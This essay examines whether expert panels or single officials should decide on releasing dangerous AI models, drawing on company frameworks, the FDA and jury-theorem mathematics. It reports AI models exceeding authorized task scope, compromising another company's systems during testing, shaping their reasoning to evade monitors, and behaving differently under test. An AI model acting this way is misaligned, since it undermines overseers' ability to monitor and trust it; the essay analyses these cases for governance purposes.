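# Expert panels or single officials: who should decide whether a dangerous AI model is released

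## The release decision and its two kinds of error

A release decision is the choice to release an AI model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT), release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. The company behind ChatGPT, OpenAI, made two such decisions in September 2026. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026) as its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of cybersecurity capability. On September 28 it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) reported that the launch was cancelled, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that it was delayed. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala,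 2026), GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests, which measured how well it kept to authorized work and how well it reported its actions.

A model that could break into well-protected computer systems was released to the public, and a later one was withheld because of how it behaved. In each case somebody had to weigh the evidence and decide. A company or government can give that job to a panel of experts or to one accountable person, and it is not obvious which would decide better.

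### From tests to a decision

Most developers of the strongest models now write their own rules for release decisions. Twelve companies published or updated such rules in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped write. Most of the rules are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

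The company first chooses which harms to watch for. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a model's ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, and to speed up AI research. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

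For each kind of ability, the company then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

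The tests come next. Some are automatic, such as sets of exam questions or collections of known software flaws for the model to exploit. In others, experts work with the model directly. In one example from the cybersecurity assessment, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them, so that opening a file in the browser was enough to let the model run commands on the underlying computer.

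If the model has crossed a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that watch for misuse, or limit who may use the riskiest functions, but these measures don't eliminate the risk. OpenAI reported that on one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards back up these refusals. The risk that remains after all of them is the residual risk, and deciding whether to release the model means deciding whether to accept it. Under the governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce it. When OpenAI finds the risk acceptable, it records its reasons and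 the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop holding.

### What the tests leave open

It would be convenient if someone could read the decision off the test results. There are several reasons why nobody can.

A test records what a model did with certain prompts, tools and time, and a determined user may get more out of the model. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it. It treated Astra this way at first. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical capability and was slowing work on the model; the firm rating came only in September. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models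 would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

A test result can also depend on how someone chooses to score it. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, consists of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The pass mark is 80%, the score of an expert consensus. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused to answer many of the questions, and its score rises to 90% if each refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI uses the higher figure because the refusals may conceal knowledge, which seems a sensible precaution. Counting refusals as correct puts Astra above the marks on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, instead of two.

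Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from memory, and succeeded with that. OpenAI suspected that much of the test's material had been in the model's training data, and built a new version of the test from flaws that became known more recently.

Applying the thresholds also takes judgment because their wording is imprecise. One of the two ways to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but OpenAI gives no number for "many". For biology, the High level begins where a model gives "meaningful" assistance to a novice. Test designers have to turn such words into pass marks. In one new biology test, a model predicts how mutations will change the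 working of a human protein, with a score of 1 for perfect prediction. OpenAI concedes that a pass mark for this test is difficult to set. It settled on 0.60 for the time being, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so a panel's opinion had entered the process well before anyone asked whether to release the model, Astra, which scored 0.40.

The evidence about safeguards may conflict. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was also harder to monitor, because it had more control over the written reasoning that monitors read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that in 93% of samples Astra could follow an instruction about what its reasoning should look like, against 48% for the earlier model. The institute did not complete its tests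 of how well monitors work when Astra carries out long tasks by itself as an agent. There is no formula for weighing better behaviour against weaker monitoring. OpenAI writes that even a finding on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. Accepting the residual risk requires the same kind of judgment, with more at stake.

### False release and false hold

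A decision about whether to release a model can go wrong in two ways. A false release is releasing a model that should have been held back, and a false hold is holding back a model that was safe to release.

In a hypothetical false release, a company concludes from its tests that a model cannot guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and releases it. A month later, a user finds a way of prompting the model that gets the full instructions. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. Because the fault lay in how OpenAI contained its models during development, this was not a false release, though it may look like one.

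False holds are harder to identify, because an unreleased model leaves no record of what it would have done. GPT-6.1 Astra might have served its users without incident, but outsiders have no way to find out. The nearest thing to a visible case is OpenAI's partial hold on GPT-6 Astra, which it released with the most advanced cybersecurity functions open at first only to a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own weaknesses. If an organisation suffers an attack through a flaw that Astra would have found for it, the restriction has harmed that organisation. Whether the restriction was an error depends on how many attacks it prevented elsewhere, which nobody can count.

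One way to weigh the two errors is to compare their expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that a model, with its safeguards in place, would cause severe harm after release. Let *L* be the loss from a false release and *C* the loss from a false hold. Releasing the model carries an expected loss of *pL*, and holding it back an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Release has the lower expected loss when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* < *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a false release would be 99 times as bad as a false hold, the model should be released only if the chance of severe harm is below 1 in 100. If it would be only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 10. Two people who agree on *p* can therefore still decide differently because they disagree about how bad each error is. This calculation leaves out restricted release, which lowers *p* but usually forgoes some of the benefit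 as well.

The errors also differ in how reversible they are. A company can end a false hold at any time, although it cannot make up for the months people went without the model. Its options after a false release depend on how it released the model. GPT-6 Astra runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can withdraw access or tighten the safeguards. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Once others have copies, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

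Even withdrawing access may come too late for the risks OpenAI tracks, because it tracks a kind of ability only if the resulting harm would be felt at once or could not be remedied afterwards. This is a reason to set *L* high, but withholding a model still has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe the same tension for governments as an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

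### Whose judgment, and whose power

A panel is a group of people who each judge the same case and whose judgments are combined by discussion, vote or averaging. A single official is a named person in a company or government who makes the decision and answers for it.

Choosing between an expert panel and a single official involves two questions, whose judgment goes into the decision and who holds the decision right. A decision right is the authority to advise on a release, decide it or veto it. Judgment and power often belong to different people. An official can consult twenty experts and then decide alone. A board may have the formal power to approve a release but only sign what the chief executive submits, in which case a group holds the power and one person has supplied the judgment. At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards,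 the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Evidence about how best to estimate risk doesn't by itself show who should decide on release. If an experiment finds that the average of many estimates is more accurate than a typical single estimate, that is a good reason to collect many estimates, but not yet a reason to let the people who made them decide. The arithmetic above suggests that the two tasks might suit different people. A virologist knows more than most people about *p*, the chance that a model would help someone cause an outbreak. But the virologist has no special standing to judge how many delayed cures would be worth one prevented outbreak, and a public official arguably has more.

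The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides whether a new drug may go on sale, has separated advice from decisions in this way for decades. Its advisory committees are panels of medical professionals, scientists, patient advocates and industry representatives. At public meetings, they vote on questions from the FDA, such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks or whether an existing product should be taken off the market. FDA leadership makes the decision and can go against the vote. *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, cites the example of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that received accelerated approval despite the committee's clear opposition. The FDA is the best-documented comparison for AI releases because its officials face the same two errors, approving a harmful drug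 and keeping back a good one, and because for many drugs the panel's vote and the officials' decision are both public and can be checked against the drug's later history in use. The record is selective, however, because the FDA chooses which drugs go to a committee. Of the drugs it approved in 2010, 55% had gone to one, but by 2021 the share was 6%, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

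## Advice, decision and veto in AI companies and governments

At the FDA, advisory committees advise and the agency's leaders decide. AI companies divide the work similarly, and some also have a body that can stop a release after the decision. Companies describe these roles with loose words such as "oversee" and "approve", so it helps to define advice, decision and veto strictly before asking who holds each right.

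An adviser makes a recommendation to the decider, who may reject it. The decider's choice takes effect unless somebody with a veto blocks it. A veto holder can block or reverse a release that somebody else has chosen, but cannot order one.

To tell an adviser, a decider and a veto holder apart, we can change one participant's choice while keeping everyone else's fixed. The outcome stays the same if the adviser changes sides, but it changes if the decider does, unless someone uses a veto. A veto holder can only block a release. Let *D* be 1 if the decider chooses release and 0 otherwise, and let *V* be 1 if somebody uses a veto and 0 otherwise. The outcome is *D*(1 − *V*), where 1 means release. Advice is not in the formula because it affects the outcome only by changing *D* or *V*. It may well do so, since the adviser often knows more about the model than the decider.

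A veto reduces false releases but increases false holds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a decider would release 20% of dangerous models and hold back 10% of safe ones. A veto holder then checks every planned release and blocks half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the safe ones. False releases fall from 20% to 10% of dangerous models. False holds rise from 10% to 19% of safe models, because the veto holder blocks a tenth of the 90% that the decider let through. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous, the veto prevents half a false release per 100 models and adds about 8.5 false holds, so it is worth having only if a false release is more than about 17 times as bad as a false hold. This assumes that the veto holder's mistakes are independent of the decider's. A veto holder who reads the same test report as the decider will probably catch fewer dangerous models.

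A veto holder also has to hear of the decision in time, because a veto does almost nothing once the company has published the weights.

### Who holds which right at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detail than most about its decision process. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff compile a new model's test results into a Capabilities Report. If the model seems to need safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders.

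The SAG first considers the model's abilities. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research. It then considers the safeguards, and can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. That seems likely to make the group favour restrictions over outright holds.

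Every recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix to the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. This one person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to release the model. Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part, so that the group cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice (the appendix uses the word "filibuster"). The SAG can therefore advise on a release but has no power to veto it.

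The SAG does make some decisions at earlier stages. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. In ambiguous cases, it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. It also chooses when to request deeper testing of a model that may be close to the Critical level. These powers shape what the chief executive later sees. If the SAG rules that a minor update falls outside the framework, the company releases the update without a new Capabilities Report or a decision by the chief executive about its risks.

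The SAG may not always work as a panel. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, whose post is meant to rotate and who "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The framework does not require a vote or set a number of members who must agree. If seven members opposed a release and the chair supported it, the chair could still decide what the group recommends, and the chief executive would receive the chair's view as the group's recommendation. Nothing suggests that this has happened, and a sensible chair would report the disagreement.

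In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called for an end to leadership's power to override the SAG. The SAG would have a veto if leadership could no longer release a model against its advice, and would be the decider if leadership also had to release whatever it cleared. The case for a veto is that the chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its safety. But the chief executive would still choose the group's members, so the change might achieve little unless someone else appointed them.

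### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board has a veto. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 and, in a February update on its voluntary commitments, described it as overseeing major model releases (OpenAI, 2025).

The *Preparedness Framework*, which followed two months later, gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and require reports from leadership. The power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to the full board, so on a strict reading the committee has no veto.

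The SSC's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied with the change, and each reached an agreement with the company. The SSC stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and kept the authority to demand further safeguards, including halting a release, even where the company's thresholds would allow it. The SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough for a model at a given threshold, but the SSC is not bound by the framework and can stop a model for a danger that no threshold covers.

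Under the agreements, the committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he or she may observe the company's board meetings. The chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, also sat on OpenAI's board. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company had put particular safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

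Outsiders therefore cannot judge how effective the veto is. A committee may never have halted a release because it is passive, or because its veto is so credible that leadership never sends it a model it would stop, and the public record would look the same in both cases.

The committee has less power over the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides in the usual way. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a more formal procedure, in which OpenAI's legal department oversees updates and the company presents material ones to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". Presenting an update to the SSC does not amount to asking for its approval. The person who decides on releases can therefore also loosen the standard for them, unless the board steps in.

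The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are demanding, but deciding whether they are met takes the same kind of judgment as deciding on a release, and leadership would again have the final say.

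OpenAI's framework had been in force for over a year when *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18, 2026 that the company was revising it. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The dispute matters for decision rights because an advisory group depends on the people who test models and write up the results. A company could weaken the SAG's advice by reducing that staff, even if it left the group's formal position unchanged.

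### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. Under the May 2025 version, staff who had tested a model reported on its capabilities, gathered comments from inside the company and sent everything to the two officers, who made the final decision. Before going ahead, the officers had to share the decision and the supporting material with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

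Read literally, the policy requires both officers to agree, which gives each a veto over the other. This arrangement falls between a panel and a single official. The public still knows whom to blame, and the second officer adds a check. That check is only as strong as the second officer's independence, however, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is a senior member of the same company. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is one of its founders. The board and the trust had a right to see the decision before it took effect, but the policy did not require their consent. A board can always overrule or dismiss a chief executive through its ordinary powers.

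Google DeepMind relies more on groups. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which the company's governance bodies review and approve. The framework's examples of such bodies are an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, and a Trust and Safety council at Google. Because these councils approve plans rather than only comment on them, they have a stronger position on paper than OpenAI's SAG. But the framework does not specify which council must approve a given plan, what happens if two of them disagree, who their members are, or how they reach a decision. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the councils make the decision or only confirm one that executives have already made.

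The AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models, goes furthest towards individual responsibility. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provides for risk owners, who each answer for one area of risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. The document does not name them. Risk owners must proactively reduce the risk assigned to them, but this duty does not by itself give them the right to decide on a release. A person responsible for biological risk may have no power to stop a release that increases it, and would then have to answer for somebody else's choice if the model caused harm.

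The names of the bodies at the four developers are a poor guide to who makes the decision. OpenAI has the most elaborate set of committees but leaves the decision to one person. Anthropic has fewer formal bodies and requires two people to decide. In both companies, the experts who know most about the tests advise the executives, who make the decision.

### What governments may do

So far, governments have taken only a small role in deciding whether a model is released. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models, and the state can penalise those that don't. Developers do not need the state's permission to release a particular model, but the law makes it easier for others to see whether a company has followed its own rules.

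The European Union has something closer to a veto. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and may fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so it will normally act after release, which is too late for a model whose weights are public.

EU law has also added an overseer inside OpenAI for releases in Europe. The company's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its most capable models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees their risks for EU purposes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't state whether this board can block a model that the chief executive in San Francisco has approved.

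Public testing bodies have a narrower role. The UK AI Security Institute examined GPT-6 Astra before release and found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute had limited time, did not directly test whether Astra would succeed in evading monitors, and made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. The institute gave one piece of evidence to the people who would advise and decide, but it made no recommendation, so its work was not even advice in the sense defined above.

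In the United States, Executive Order 14409 concerns the federal review of frontier models, but the government has not published the review framework, so it is unclear who would decide. Under the order, federal experts might send their findings to the company, which could ignore them. Alternatively, an official might be able to delay a model, or companies might need clearance to release any model above a certain level. These arrangements differ in who has the last word, and they would produce very different numbers of false releases and false holds from the same tests.

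### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

The rules matter less than how companies apply them, and two decisions in 2025 set a pattern that later ones followed. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, treating it as High in biology without definite evidence that it had reached that level. In both cases the company's own staff judged the evidence, with some help from outside testers, and the company made the decision. Both companies released their models with restrictions, which let them avoid saying whether the danger was real.

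In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but withheld it from the general public. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions on safeguards, although a company may also restrict a model for reasons its policy does not cover.

In June, White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Formally, the request was advice, and the decision remained OpenAI's. In practice, a White House request carries more weight than an advisory group's memo, because the government is a large customer of AI companies and can regulate them. An executive might comply even though no law required it. Under the formula at the start of this section, the decision would then count as the company's, although the judgment behind it came from officials who did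 not have to explain themselves in public.

The release of GPT-6 Astra is more fully documented. After its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. In August, when it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the tighter safeguards to both the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra. The company held back a large training run for future versions of the model for more than two weeks and restarted it on August 28.

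These were decisions about development, which come before the release decision under the *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the Critical level, the 2025 version requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Within OpenAI, automated monitors also watched Astra's behaviour and alerted on-call staff, who could shut down a task. Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use by employees. Both checks are a form of veto and, unlike the SAG's advice, are binding. However, they apply to the model's use within the company, not to whether to sell it.

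Several groups of experts judged Astra's abilities, and their findings differed somewhat. OpenAI's specialists set the model to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

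OpenAI's threshold refers to hardened targets, so a panel seeing these results could have disagreed about whether Astra was Critical. The two findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed. A single success against a hardened system is also better evidence of what a model can do than several failures. OpenAI settled on Critical, which was the cautious reading because it committed the company to stronger safeguards.

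On September 1, OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's September 3 safety overview identifies a person or committee that made the decision, and both use "we" throughout. But according to the system card, an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient for Astra's public launch".

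This matches the procedure on paper, in which the SAG advises and leadership decides. The wording suggests, without stating, that the SAG and leadership agreed, and it leaves out how many SAG members were in favour. Neither announcement mentions the SSC, which may have reviewed the release and let it pass, or may have received a report and taken no action. A release goes ahead whether a veto holder approves it or never looks at it, but the veto holder adds a judgment only in the first case.

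On September 28, OpenAI decided to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

The reason given concerns the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and the *Preparedness Framework* covers such concerns. When a model reaches the High or Critical level, the company must also show that it is safe from misalignment, meaning harmful actions that nobody asked for. One way is to show that the model reliably follows instructions. A model that goes beyond its assigned tasks weakens that argument, and this matters more the more capable the model is. On this reading, GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test already in the framework.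 But the framework has no numerical pass mark for good behaviour, so someone had to decide that "not quite" was insufficient.

CBS News attributes the choice to OpenAI as a company, which is consistent with at least three accounts, each of which would be evidence for a different design. The SAG may have advised against release and leadership may have accepted the advice, which would show that advice can work without binding force. Leadership may instead have held the model back on its own initiative. If the chief executive acted alone, a single official gave up a product launch for safety, which critics of giving one person the decision would not have predicted. Or the SSC may have used its veto or threatened to, in which case the veto that the attorneys general secured has had an effect.

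OpenAI's rules require it to document the SAG's decision and reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation. The company promises to publish its reasoning for a deployment, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, but not a vote count or the dissenters' arguments. Other developers almost never publish these either. People outside OpenAI cannot compare the SAG's advice with the chief executive's decision, as they can compare an FDA committee's vote with the agency's decision, so they cannot tell how often the chief executive goes against the group's advice or which of them tends to be right.

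## When several judgments beat one, and which voting rule to use

Even without a record of the SAG's votes, probability theory can show when several judgments should be more accurate than one, and how many votes in favour a release should need. The answers depend heavily on assumptions about the reviewers, and some of those assumptions are doubtful for people who assess AI models.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

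The classic argument for a panel is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, *n* judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and the majority wins (*n* is odd, to rule out ties). If every judge has the same probability *a* of being right, *a* is above one half, and the judges' errors are independent, then a larger panel is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as *n* grows.

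If five judges are each right 70% of the time, the chance that three particular judges are right and the other two wrong is 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 0.031. There are ten ways to pick the three, so exactly three judges are right with probability 0.309. Exactly four are right with probability 0.360, and all five with probability 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With three judges it is right 78% of the time, and with eleven, 92%. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single judge when each judge is usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

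The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model would cause severe harm with its safeguards in place is such a question, even if nobody can answer it with certainty. The release decision also depends on how bad each kind of error would be, so in what follows the reviewers agree on that beforehand and vote only on whether the model is safe enough to release.

When panel members differ in ability, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best member alone. If one expert is right 90% of the time and her two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the colleagues sometimes outvote her when she is right. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, whoever designs a panel seldom knows how competent each member is.

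A reviewer can also have high average accuracy and still be useless. If 95 models in 100 are safe, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time, but a panel of a hundred such reviewers would release every dangerous model. Reviewers need to be right more than half the time on dangerous models and, separately, on safe ones.

Independence is the hardest premise to satisfy. A secret ballot prevents judges from copying each other's votes, but anything that influences several judges at once, such as a misleading witness, still makes them likely to err on the same case. Suppose the evidence is a good guide in nine cases out of ten, and each judge is then right 75% of the time. In the tenth case the evidence misleads, and each judge is right 25% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 82% of the time, instead of the 84% it would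 reach if the judges' errors were independent. A panel of thousands would be right only 90% of the time, because it would almost always get the tenth case wrong. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem in which a growing group's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

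### Reviewers who read the same report

A panel can also average its members' numerical estimates. The error in these estimates combines bias, which is error in a consistent direction, and noise, which is unwanted scatter between judgments of the same case. Suppose reviewers estimate what share of attacks a model's safeguards will stop. Their estimates are five percentage points too high on average, which is the bias, and have a standard deviation of ten points, which is the noise. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces the noise to about three points, but the bias remains at five points however many reviewers take part.

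Averaging removes less of the noise when the reviewers tend to err together. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of correlated sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. With equally accurate sources and the same correlation between every pair, the equivalent number is

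*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent reviewers. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation no panel can be worth more than two independent reviewers. In the example about safeguards, averaging the ten correlated estimates reduces the noise from ten points to 7.4, while averaging ten independent estimates would reduce it to about three.

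A correlation of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies in which experts' estimates correlated at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the formula uses the correlation between experts' errors, and estimates also agree when several experts are right.

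To measure experts' errors, researchers need questions with known answers. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) used such questions from panels run by the Delft University of Technology. In one panel, eight experts had assessed how material disperses in the atmosphere, for a study by US and European nuclear authorities. Kallen and Cooke recorded only whether each estimate was too high or too low, and found an average correlation between experts of about 0.55. On 10 of the 23 test questions, all eight experts erred on the same side. If each expert had kept the same overall tendency to err high or low but erred independently, this would be expected on fewer than one of the 23. By the formula, the eight experts were worth fewer than two independent ones, though this is only a rough guide because the formula needs the size of the errors as well as their direction.

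That panel was among the more correlated. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels they tested. They thought this was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But the other panels had mostly answered fewer test questions, so the statistical test may have been too weak to detect a correlation in them.

Reviewers of an AI model are likely to make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence. The members of OpenAI's SAG, for example, all read the same staff reports. If the testers overlooked an effective jailbreak, the reviewers will probably all overrate the safeguards. Choices about scoring also affect every reviewer. If OpenAI had reported only the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two scores for laboratory knowledge, every reader would have been less worried. Adding reviewers reduces the noise in how people interpret a report,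 but it cannot supply evidence that the report lacks. Discussion before the vote can make the reviewers' errors even more correlated.

Choosing reviewers simply because they disagree would be a mistake. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts combine the same pieces of information with different weights and some random error. Their estimates become more alike as they share more information, and less alike as they become more careless. Low correlation between panel members' estimates may therefore just mean that the members are unreliable. When the reviewers are individually competent, disagreement can make their average much more accurate. Suppose each of five experts' estimates correlates at 0.5 with the truth. By a formula that Broomell and Budescu take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, the correlation between their average and the truth is 0.55 if the experts' estimates correlate with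 each other at 0.8, and 0.83 if they correlate at 0.2. A company may gain more from a fifth reviewer with a different background than from one who is slightly better but thinks like the other four.

Gathering separate evidence is a more direct remedy. When OpenAI's specialists and the security company Irregular each tested Astra, they used different targets and conditions, so a flaw in one set of tests need not have affected the other. Even separate tests may share a hidden cause of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient, whose physiology may distort every result. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could mislead separate teams in the same way.

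### How many votes a release should need

A company with a panel still needs to decide how many members must favour a release. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, answered this question in general for organisations that accept or reject projects. In their model, each of *n* members evaluates a project, and it goes ahead if at least *k* approve. Raising *k* stops more bad projects but also more good ones. The best *k* depends on how often members err, what share of projects are bad, and how the harm from accepting a bad project compares with the loss from rejecting a good one.

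Suppose five reviewers assess each model, and 5% of the models are dangerous. Each reviewer misjudges 20% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent. A false hold does 1 unit of harm, and a false release does 100.

If the company follows a single reviewer, it releases a fifth of the dangerous models. These releases make up 1% of all models reviewed, and each causes a loss of 100 units, which averages 1.00 per model reviewed. The company also holds back a fifth of the safe models, which adds 0.19 and brings the expected loss to 1.19 per model. If it releases nothing, it loses one unit for each of the 95 safe models in every 100, or 0.95 per model. Under these assumptions, following one reviewer is worse than releasing nothing.

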